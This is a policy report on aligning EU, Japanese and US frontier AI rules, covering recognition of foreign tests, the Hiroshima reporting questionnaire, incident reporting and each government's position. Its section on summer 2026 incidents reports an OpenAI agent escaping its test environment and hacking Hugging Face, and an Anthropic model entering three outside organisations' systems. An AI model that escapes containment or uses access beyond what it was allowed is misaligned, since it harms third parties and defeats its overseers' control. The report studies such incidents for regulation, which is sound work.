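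### Is there anything for the EU to recognise?

The central objection to recognition has little to do with the quality of testing. It runs as follows:

1. The EU can recognise another country's assessments only if that country imposes comparable duties on companies.
2. The guidance in Japan and at US federal level is largely voluntary.
3. Therefore, the EU has nothing to recognise.

#### Are comparable duties necessary?

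Voluntary guidance can hardly be equivalent to a duty backed by fines, because companies are free to ignore it. The AI Act also has no procedure for declaring a foreign AI law equivalent, so even if Japan copied the Act exactly, recognising the Japanese law would require a treaty or a change in EU law.

The July 2026 amendments created an equivalence test, but only for the EU's own product laws. If one of these laws protects people as well as a requirement in the AI Act does, the Commission can limit that requirement for the products the law covers. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify when this applies. So the EU is willing to accept different rules as equally protective, at least when both sets are binding EU law.

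The premise is false for other kinds of recognition, as the table shows.

| What the EU would accept | Must the other country have binding AI duties? | What else is needed | Legal basis today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with foreign rules | Yes | A finding that the protection is as good | None in the AI Act |
| A check by a foreign testing body | No | A competent, independent body and an agreement with its country | Article 39 |
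| A foreign test of a general-purpose model | No | Methods and records that the AI Office can examine | The AI Office's discretion, and the Code's rules on outside evaluators |

The EU would get little in return for recognising testing bodies in countries where AI rules are voluntary. Under a mutual recognition agreement, each side normally accepts the other's certificates, but neither Japan nor the US federal government requires a certificate for AI, so European laboratories would gain nothing. A European developer can already show its EU technical file to a customer in Tokyo or Chicago without approval from an agency there. The EU might still want an agreement to relieve a shortage of notified bodies, or accept one in exchange for a concession in another sector.

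#### Are the foreign rules really voluntary?

The second premise is mostly right, but the wording "at US federal level" leaves out the binding frontier AI laws of California and New York. Among other things, California requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators and recognised standards.

These duties are much closer to the Code's than anything at the US federal level. But the US Constitution does not let states make treaties, so California could not sign the kind of agreement that Article 39 requires. The AI Office could still use a Californian report as evidence without an agreement, because the report is public.

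#### Can voluntary rules become verifiable?

Supporters of recognition can reply that voluntary rules often become enforceable in other ways. A Japanese bank can write the AI Guidelines for Business into its contract with a software supplier, require an audit and sue if the supplier breaches the contract. Governments can do the same when they buy AI. Dhiman notes that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the AI RMF as an expected baseline, and Japan adopted new procurement guidance for generative AI in June 2026. An accredited auditor can check compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 even if no customer is involved.

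Voluntary rules can influence how suppliers behave. A supplier that has promised a bank to test for bias, and has to show the results to an auditor, may behave much like one under a legal duty, and the evidence it produces can be just as good.

However, each mechanism covers only part of what a law does. The bank can save money by waiving a contractual promise, and a job applicant harmed by the software usually cannot enforce a contract between two companies. Procurement rules apply only to what the government buys, and a developer that dislikes them can sell to other customers. An ISO certificate has the limits described above.

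Such arrangements can also disappear quickly. Colorado's original AI Act went further than most by letting companies cite compliance with the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 as a legal defence. According to Dhiman, the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. An EU decision that relied on the old law would have lost part of its basis within about two years.

The EU already accepts voluntary but enforceable commitments for transfers of personal data to the United States. Something similar might work for AI if Congress gave an American agency the power to enforce developers' commitments. The draft bill under which CAISI would license private auditors is not quite enough, because developers could ignore the auditors' recommendations.

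The objection therefore rules out equivalence for now, and it explains why neither side is rushing to negotiate over testing bodies. But it is almost no reason to reject foreign evidence. A count of how often a model produces a working cyberattack is equally informative whether a statute or contract required the test or the developer volunteered for it, provided that the AI Office can see how the testers got the number.

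## Reporting risks and incidents in a common form

The AI Office can use a test from Tokyo or Washington only if the testers recorded the details it needs and it is allowed to read them. Governments may find it easier to agree on a common report than on a common rule, because a rule must define how much risk is too much, and the three jurisdictions disagree about that. A report only sets out what a company did and found, so each government can draw its own conclusion from it. The company already has most of the facts, and a voluntary report needs no new law.

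Company accounts show that a common reporting form can work across countries. Since 2007 the US securities regulator has let foreign companies file accounts under international standards without redoing the figures under American rules. Investors can read the same accounts and still disagree about what the shares are worth. However, auditors check these accounts, whereas nobody checks most reports on AI risk.

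### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

Japan, the United States and the EU have agreed on one voluntary text for developers of advanced AI. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, completed in 2023 under Japan's presidency, lists 11 actions. Under the code, developers should test for serious risks before release, including CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination and threats to democracy. They should publish a report on every significant new release, with details of safety evaluations and red-teaming results. They should also share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with governments, researchers and each other.

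This list of risks covers CAISI's security threats and the rights that matter most to the EU. The G7 could agree on it partly because the code lets each jurisdiction carry out the actions in its own way and calls for companies to consider the risks "as appropriate".

The G7 also promised tools to monitor whether developers followed the code. It later gave this job to the OECD, which launched a reporting questionnaire in February 2025. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026; HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). The sections cover identifying risks, managing them, public reporting, company governance and incidents, labels for AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society.

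Organisations report once a year, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information or let more than a year pass without reporting, but somebody else would usually have to expose the inaccuracy first.

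#### Who has reported

By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, some of them from organisations that reported in both years.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| EU | 4 (Germany 2, Denmark 1, Romania 1) | 13 (France 10, Germany 1, Luxembourg 1, Romania 1) |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
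| Total | 25 | 35 |

Nearly all the growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of the second version of the questionnaire. The French reports come mostly from smaller companies, but also from the Paris transport operator RATP. In May, the OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report. Mistral AI, France's best-known model developer, was one of them but had not reported by 19 November. Amazon and SoftBank had also pledged, but neither had renewed its 2025 report.

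The Japanese figures are the most encouraging for harmonisation. No Japanese company was among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments or on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code of Practice, yet Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT and Rakuten have each filed two Hiroshima reports. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have also filed two each. The Hiroshima report is the only common form that large developers and technology companies in both Japan and the United States have filled in regularly.

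#### What the answers are worth

The OECD (2025) analysed the first round and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing. The finding may well be true, but it is based on the organisations' own descriptions.

Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the first reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found the reports hard to compare. Lengths ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one wrote mainly about specific models, and ten mixed the two. Most did not separate what they already did from what they planned. They described red teaming and safety tests but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well these worked.

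Some of the largest developers gave the least detail. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic answered one of the eight questions on identifying risks with "yes" and the other seven by directing readers to its website. The website may contain better information than a short answer could, but Anthropic can change it at any time, so a reader in 2027 may not be able to find out what the company reported in 2025.

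The wording of the questions was partly to blame, because many asked only whether an organisation did something, which encourages a yes answer, and not how it did it. Researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed scoring the reports, but companies they interviewed objected. Bogen and colleagues suggest milder changes, including minimum expectations for each answer, more numbers, and a note of which parts an independent auditor has checked.

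The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, released in May 2026, separates model developers from companies that build or use applications, and replaces many open questions with tick boxes. Readers can now count how many developers report using outside red teams. But a company that hired two testers for an afternoon can tick the same box as one that hired twenty for three months, and the OECD still doesn't verify the answers.

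Governments could give the reports more weight by building the code into their own rules, as CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* proposed. For now, the OECD tells participants that a Hiroshima report does not count as compliance with any other framework.

### The safety report for the AI Office

The EU's Code of Practice requires a much more detailed report, and a regulator reads it. A signatory has to send the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model with systemic risk on the market. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the chapter on safety and security, set out the contents:

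- a description of the model and how it behaves
- the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with an account of how the testers ran and scored them and how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safety and security mitigations
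- reports from outside evaluators, where there are any

Requiring random samples prevents a company that follows the rule honestly from picking only its most flattering transcripts. The company must also update the report when something undermines its reasoning. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

California's law falls between the Hiroshima questionnaire and the EU report. Large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment for each new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. New York's law will require similar disclosures from January 2027.

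The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from the American evaluation organisation METR, could serve both California and the EU. It draws mainly on the EU's Code and to a lesser extent on California's law, and it lists what the model report should contain. It's only an example for an imaginary developer, but it suggests that differences in paperwork are a small part of the problem.

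### One biological test, five readers

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. It asks 40 people without laboratory training to plan a harmless procedure that resembles one step of the work. Half can use the model, and the other half can use only an internet search. Nine of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with four of the other 20.

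| Report | What the developer has to disclose about the test | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima questionnaire, version 2.0 | Whether it sets thresholds for CBRN capabilities, what kinds of test it runs, and whether it publishes a summary of results | Anyone |
| EU model report | The figures, the method, sample outputs and the resulting estimate of risk | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary |
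| California transparency report | A summary of the risk assessment and its results | Anyone, apart from blacked-out passages |
| CAISI | Whatever its agreement with the developer provides for | CAISI and the officials it reports to |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | Foreseeable risks, as appropriate | Companies that build on the model |

The missing details would change how a government reads the result. The success rate more than doubled, from 20 to 45 percent, but the groups were small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in favour of the internet group to 53 points in favour of the group with the model. The AI Office could calculate this interval from the model report. A reader of the California summary might learn only that the model gave amateurs "some" help, and a reader of the Hiroshima report might learn only that the company tests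 for such risks.

J-AISI, which may have to advise the Japanese government on the same model, has no right to any of the confidential versions.

### What evaluators should publish

Evaluators also write reports, and in 2026 members of the Network published a series of posts on good practice for them, with contributions from Canada, France, Singapore and the AI Office's safety unit. In its post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends openness by default. It asks evaluators for much the same details as the Network's best practice guide, such as settings and margins of error, and also asks them to disclose any ties to the developer.

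Evaluators should withhold test questions that contain dangerous knowledge, methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and questions that developers could use to train their next model. The department suggests sharing the rest according to audience. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as the Network's members could get sensitive details under suitable controls, and the developer would learn about the weaknesses it needs to fix.

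For the biological test, this means the evaluator would publish the scores and explain how experts wrote and checked the tasks, perhaps with a few invented examples. The real tasks would go only to carefully vetted people with a legitimate need for them. J-AISI, CAISI and the AI Office all belong to the Network, so they are obvious candidates to receive them. But the post is only advice and does not oblige an evaluator in one country to send anything to an institute in another.

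#### What evaluators leave out

Current practice falls far short of this advice. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a tool that collects published test results and checks what information comes with them. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the model's temperature or the maximum length of its answers. When a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside party supplied these settings 16.6 percent of the time and the developer never did. The median benchmark had only 10.7 percent of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for.

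Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in about half the cases.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The tool relies on community databases and automatic extraction, which may miss a setting given only in an appendix, and many of the benchmarks test ordinary skills such as mathematics or programming. Even so, a government relying on published foreign results today usually could not repeat them. A common form with a handful of compulsory fields would fix much of this with little effort, because testers know the settings when they run the test.

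### When something goes wrong

Incident reports need to arrive faster than risk assessments and should be easier to standardise, because they are mostly factual. But Japan, the United States and the European Union still differ on what counts as an incident.

The EU has two sets of incident-reporting duties. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, although this will have no practical effect until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines for this. Signatories have two days if their model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, according to the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI (2025), and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law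 firm BCLP.

| Arrangement | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | National authorities |
| Code of Practice | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | AI Office |
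| California | Catastrophic harm; death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency services office |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California | 72 hours | A state office |
| US federal government | No general duty for AI developers | None | Nobody |
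| Japan | No general duty for AI developers | None | Nobody, unless another law applies |

Under Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, providers should tell their users about incidents. If an incident leaks personal data, the company may also have to notify the privacy regulator, normally within three to five days. The government can look into harmful uses of AI under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, but it may first learn of them from news reports.

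#### The incidents of summer 2026

The European duties had an early test. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent both companies requests for information in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient.

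Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such cases (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI may have reported more than the law required.

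A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not sent a formal report about another incident, known as "RubyGems", but that the AI Office knew about it and was in touch with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before the duty to report applies.

These definitions mostly depend on harm that has already happened, so they can miss important warnings, such as a break-in by an agent that escapes its test environment but does little damage. Under the Code, such a break-in could qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach. In California it might not count if nobody was hurt, unless it involved a kind of deception that the state's law covers. In Japan and under US federal law, AI rules would not require the developer to report it. A shared definition that included near misses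 would therefore achieve more than identical reporting deadlines.

#### The OECD's common format

The OECD has done much of the preparatory work. In 2024 it proposed definitions for an AI incident, in which an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard, in which it plausibly could. The break-ins would have counted as at least hazards even if they had done no damage. In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting incidents, with 29 criteria such as what happened, who was harmed and what the system was doing at the time. Countries can adopt the framework and still decide which incidents companies must report.

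When the European Commission published draft guidance and a template for reporting incidents involving high-risk systems in 2025, it said it wanted the reports to fit the OECD format. The law firm Freshfields points out that the draft guidance covers only high-risk systems. The Commission published a separate template for general-purpose models with systemic risk on 4 November 2025, based on what the Code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's stated effort to match the OECD format therefore concerns the part of the AI Act least related to CAISI's and J-AISI's work.

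The contents of the two reports would not be hard to combine. A report under the Code covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and the underlying cause. A report to California covers the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it arose from the company's own use of the model. A developer could put all of this in one file and send it to both authorities, and J-AISI could accept the same file from any company willing to provide it.

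### Why information stays where it is

A common form will not help much if companies and governments are unwilling to share the information they put in it. The most common reason for withholding information is to protect trade secrets. Under the Hiroshima code, companies should protect intellectual property when they report, and the OECD tells them to leave out anything confidential because it publishes their answers without screening them. A public report is therefore the wrong place for details of how a safeguard works or how testers defeated it.

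The AI Office can receive such details because EU law requires it to protect confidential information, but that law also limits what it can share. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries only if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. J-AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so it is unclear whether they would qualify even with an agreement.

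Classified tests create a harder problem. The Code normally requires developers to give the AI Office the whole model report, but they can remove passages if national security law obliges them to. Suppose the NSA's classified tests show that a model is much better at hacking than the developer's own tests did. The developer might then have to leave the most important result out of its report. The AI Office could run its own cyber tests, but it would not know what the NSA had found.

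Companies also worry about where information they share voluntarily will end up. A developer may show CAISI or J-AISI less if it expects embarrassing results to reach the AI Office, which can fine it. The information requests of October 2026 give this fear some support, since they followed voluntary disclosures. But no foreign institute is known to have passed anything on in that case, and silence would also have been risky, because the organisations that the agents hacked could have gone public.

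The Commission holds that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

For now, developers share some sensitive information with each other instead. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes the agreement as narrowly limited to national security and public safety. It may help one company fix a flaw that another has found, but it gives none of the three public bodies a right to the information.

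Aviation offers a model for reporting AI incidents. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. CAISI and J-AISI could receive AI reports on similar terms, since neither can punish anyone. Anonymity would be harder to preserve, because there are so few frontier developers that a description of the model would often reveal the company. The AI Office also could not promise to ignore an incident that the AI Act required the developer to report, so this protection would work best for near misses that fall outside the Act.

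## The case for and against alignment, and where governments stand

Governments could set up anonymous reporting of near misses without agreeing on much else. Aligning the rules themselves would take far more agreement, and not everyone thinks it would be worth the trouble. The argument for it usually runs as follows:

1. Frontier models cross borders, so no country can control their risks alone.
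2. Different rules in each country cost developers money without making anyone safer.
3. Gaps between the rules let developers move risky work to wherever the rules are weakest.
4. Common rules are attainable.
5. Therefore, governments should align their rules.

All four premises are partly true, but they support some forms of alignment much better than others.

### Do frontier models cross borders?

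Someone in Osaka or Lyon can often use a new model from San Francisco on the day of its release. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a signed declaration from November 2026, starts from this point and describes the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global".

But a government can stop a model from crossing its border. In June 2026 the United States withdrew access to Anthropic's most advanced models. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, cites this as evidence that Washington can cut Europe off with a single decision. If American officials decide which models foreigners may use, Europe and Japan seem to have less need for common rules on those models.

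However, export controls can block a country's access to a model without protecting that country from the model's misuse. A criminal in a country with access can use the model to attack a hospital in a country without it. The controls also do little about open models, since anyone who has downloaded one can copy it.

The first premise therefore holds for cyberattacks and weapons. It is much weaker for the hiring tool described earlier, because most of the harm from an unfair shortlist occurs in the country where the employer uses the tool. A French rule against such shortlists protects French applicants whether or not Japan has the same rule.

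### What do different rules cost?

The best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies. In 2021 it estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. A study funded by the Commission had put the cost of compliance at up to 17 percent of investment in an AI system, and the Center applied that figure to forecasts of AI spending. CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the study, objected that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that were not already taking any of the required precautions.

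The benefit of alignment is the money a company saves by not repeating work for Japan and the United States. Even a correct figure would not measure that saving, and there seems to be no good public estimate of it for frontier models. It may be fairly small at present, because Japan's rules and most American federal ones are voluntary, and a developer that finds the extra paperwork too expensive can skip it. The saving would grow if either country made its rules binding.

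It is also doubtful that different rules add nothing to safety. Suppose any one test has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If three institutes use different tests whose errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.2³ = 0.008, or less than 1 percent

If all three use the same flawed test, the chance stays close to 20 percent. Real tests fall in between, because evaluators read the same papers and borrow each other's benchmarks.

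Common rules can spread a regulator's mistake across countries, as they have in banking. In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), the Yale law professor Roberta Romano argued that the Basel accords, which set common capital rules, had pushed banks in many countries towards similar strategies. Before the crash of 2008, for instance, banks on both sides of the Atlantic held highly rated mortgage securities, for which the rules required little capital.

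This is a good objection to a single compulsory test but a weak one to a common report, since making a developer describe the same model three times doesn't make anyone safer. Three institutes can try to break a model's safeguards in different ways and still record their settings in the same format.

### Does risky work move?

The AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, so a developer can't escape it by moving from Paris to Tokyo unless it gives up its European customers. In a related case, economists studying whether factories move to countries with weak environmental laws have generally found a smaller effect than people feared, because regulation is only one of many factors in where companies put factories. Many of the leading AI developers still have their headquarters in California, although it has one of the few binding laws on frontier safety.

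Work done before release is easier to move. A company can train a model and use it internally for months anywhere with enough chips and electricity, without selling it in Europe. The break-ins of summer 2026 show that a model can do damage at this stage, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers those break-ins. No developer is publicly known to have chosen a location to avoid safety rules, so the third premise describes more a plausible future problem than a present one.

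#### The weakest standard

A common rule could lower standards, because when a text needs every government's consent, the least willing one has the most influence over it. This has already happened on a small scale in the Network, whose consensus leaves out the risk models that the EU's Code of Practice requires.

The usual solution is to agree on a minimum and let each government go further, as the EU does in much of its environmental law. But trade rules can discourage governments from exceeding the minimum. For goods, the World Trade Organization presumes that a regulation based on an international standard is not an unnecessary barrier to trade, while a government with stricter rules may have to justify them. It is unclear how far this applies to a model sold as an online service, but American negotiators could argue in trade talks either way that stricter rules need justification. The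 EU would therefore have reason to insist on an explicit right to set stricter rules before it signed a weak common text.

### Are common rules attainable, and is it too soon?

The G7's 11 actions for developers and the Network's guidance on testing show that governments can agree on voluntary texts. Neither has required a government to change its law or accept a risk it would otherwise have rejected. For binding rules, the fourth premise is currently close to false, mainly because of the American position described below.

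Some people would rather delay alignment even if agreement were possible, because testing methods are immature. The Network's joint exercises provide good evidence that they are. AI judges proved unreliable and some benchmarks were out of date before testing began, so a treaty that prescribed those tests would have been obsolete almost at once.

Waiting also makes the rules more expensive to change, because companies will have built their compliance systems around three separate sets and officials will have learned to enforce them. A sensible compromise would be to agree now on the details that go out of date slowly, such as which settings a tester records and what counts as a near miss, and to keep the choice of tests in guidance that governments can revise every year.

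#### The value of experiment

There is also a case for deliberately keeping the rules different. In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Europe's binding duties, California's disclosure law and Japan's voluntary guidelines could be seen as three such experiments. Nobody knows which approach works best, and a single global rule would make it harder to find out.

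As experiments, though, the different rules have two problems. First, the effects of one jurisdiction's rules spread to others. If OpenAI improves a safeguard to satisfy the AI Office, its customers in Japan probably get the improvement too, so Japan might have few incidents because of European law. Second, California and the EU define incidents differently, so one could seem more dangerous than the other even if the same things happened in both. Supporters of regulatory experiments should therefore want common definitions and incident reports, even if they oppose common rules.

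### The American position

The second Trump administration has been hostile to international AI rules from the start. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. President Emmanuel Macron replied that AI needed rules to move forward. Sixty countries and organisations, including Japan and the EU, signed the summit's declaration, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable*. The United States refused to sign. Britain also refused, but for the nearly opposite reason that it thought the text did not go far enough on national security.

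That September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

President Trump's remarks in November 2026 were more mixed. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added, "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

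These remarks can be reconciled. The administration is willing to act on some of the dangers, as it has used export controls on American models and arranged voluntary tests of their hacking abilities. But it objects to general rules that would bind American companies, especially rules written abroad. It could therefore accept a shared method for measuring cyber capabilities without changing its position, but it could hardly accept a shared duty to withhold models that score too high.

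#### The link to trade

American officials have repeatedly brought European digital rules into trade talks. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. In a joint statement on trade that month, the EU and US promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", without specifying which laws they meant. In November 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went to Brussels and linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

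The trade pressure mainly targeted the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets. The AI Act was at most a secondary target, but it could easily become a main one because American companies make most of the models it regulates as systemic risks. Trade pressure might produce some alignment, but only by weakening European rules. It would also give European politicians a reason to distrust technical proposals from CAISI, which has instructions to oppose burdensome foreign regulation.

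### The European position

The European Commission has defended its right to regulate while making its AI law easier to comply with. In July 2025, after companies asked for a delay to the AI Act, a spokesman said there would be no pause or grace period. In August, the Commission responded to Trump's threat by calling regulating economic activity on European territory a sovereign right. But in November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, and the delay became law in July 2026.

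The details of the delay do not fit very well with the idea that the EU gave in to American pressure, though critics could reasonably see it that way. The delay helps European makers of medical devices and recruitment software at least as much as American companies. The EU did not change the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it gave the AI Office more power over these companies' own products. The official reason for the delay, that the technical standards were late, is also true. American pressure may still have made the delay more attractive to some governments.

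The Commission also wants other countries to adopt stricter rules. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. The AI Act already requires roughly this kind of testing for the most advanced models, so the EU would have little to change at home, while the United States would have to reverse its policy to agree to it.

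The EU makes few of the models it regulates, which weakens its position in such negotiations. Blablová and colleagues list limited development of frontier models and dependence on American models, cloud services and hardware among its disadvantages. The AI Office can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but Europeans would then lose its benefits while people elsewhere went on using it.

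### The Japanese position

Japan presents itself as able to bring the others together. At the Paris meeting of 9 November 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi named cyberattacks and loss of control as new security problems and said international cooperation was essential, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She wanted governments to discuss how to promote innovation while dealing with risks, and repeated that Japan hoped to host an AI summit soon.

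On 10 July she had told Onoda, the minister in charge, to start working quickly with the countries concerned to arrange a summit, according to 首相官邸's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), her office's account of a meeting on AI strategy. In the same speech she promised to strengthen J-AISI and to review the AI Promotion Act and related rules so that the government can evaluate high-performance AI.

The review could matter more than the summit. If it leads to a legal power to test advanced models, the EU will be able to compare that power with its own law, and J-AISI will no longer depend entirely on developers' goodwill. But Takaichi did not say that testing would be compulsory. The government could also "evaluate" models by adding staff and improving voluntary agreements, which would fit its earlier policy.

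Japan has some advantages as a mediator. It led the Hiroshima process, which produced a code of conduct that all three sides accepted, and it has stayed on good terms with Washington while signing declarations that the United States refused to sign. It also has a strong interest in the result because Japanese companies use American models and sell to Europe. However, a mediator can only help parties that want a deal, and Japan has few concessions to offer on binding rules because it has no such rules for frontier developers.

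### Talks between pairs of governments

#### The EU and the United States

The EU and the United States used to have the most ambitious of these arrangements. They created the Trade and Technology Council in 2021, and in December 2022 it produced a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management. The roadmap set out three kinds of work:

- a common vocabulary
- cooperation on international standards, and a shared collection of tools and measures for trustworthy AI
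- joint monitoring of existing and emerging risks

The clearest success was the vocabulary, which became a joint glossary in 2023 with 65 terms in its first edition. The two sides do not seem to have published finished versions of the collection of tools or the system for monitoring risks. At the council's last meeting, in April 2024, they announced a dialogue between the AI Office and the American institute that later became CAISI.

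The council is no longer active, according to Blablová and colleagues. The Commission said in April 2026 that it was talking to Washington about a new dialogue on digital technologies and markets. That subject is much broader than AI safety, and the dialogue could easily become another forum for disputes over platform regulation. The roadmap's measurement work now fits better in the Network, where American and European testers already meet without negotiating over trade issues such as steel.

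#### The EU and Japan

The EU works with Japan on AI through a Digital Partnership, which dates from 2022 and covers many other subjects, such as semiconductors and undersea cables. Takaichi met the Commission's president at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June 2026, the same day the leaders had a working lunch on adopting AI safely, quickly and efficiently (首相官邸's *Ｇ７エビアン・サミット* (2026)).

Individual member states are also working with Japan. News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework* reports that Takaichi and Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed on 28 October to start a high-level Japan-Germany dialogue on AI and to work together towards the summit in Japan. Germany can help Japan with diplomacy, but it cannot offer changes to how the EU supervises general-purpose models, because only the Commission supervises them.

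Trade also causes friction between Japan and the EU. At an economic meeting connected with Merz's visit, Japan's economy minister complained that proposed European incentives for electric cars could disadvantage Japanese manufacturers. The dispute is much milder than the one between the EU and the United States, and neither side has tied it to AI rules.

#### Japan and the United States

Japan and the United States produced the crosswalks between their AI frameworks in 2024, and their cooperation continued after the change of administration in Washington. In October 2025 they signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum that includes plans to deepen the partnership between J-AISI and CAISI on measurement and standards for AI models, and to promote exports of both countries' AI products. The memorandum does not create binding duties for developers.

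Japan is therefore the only one of the three with an established government channel on AI to both of the others. For now, a test method that J-AISI developed with CAISI could probably reach Brussels more easily than one CAISI proposed directly.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

Macron hosted the Paris meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Around 50 people took part, many by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting produced a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is the most direct attempt so far to agree on a common way of assessing frontier models.

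#### Who signed

The published lists of endorsing countries differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and states that the declaration was still open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

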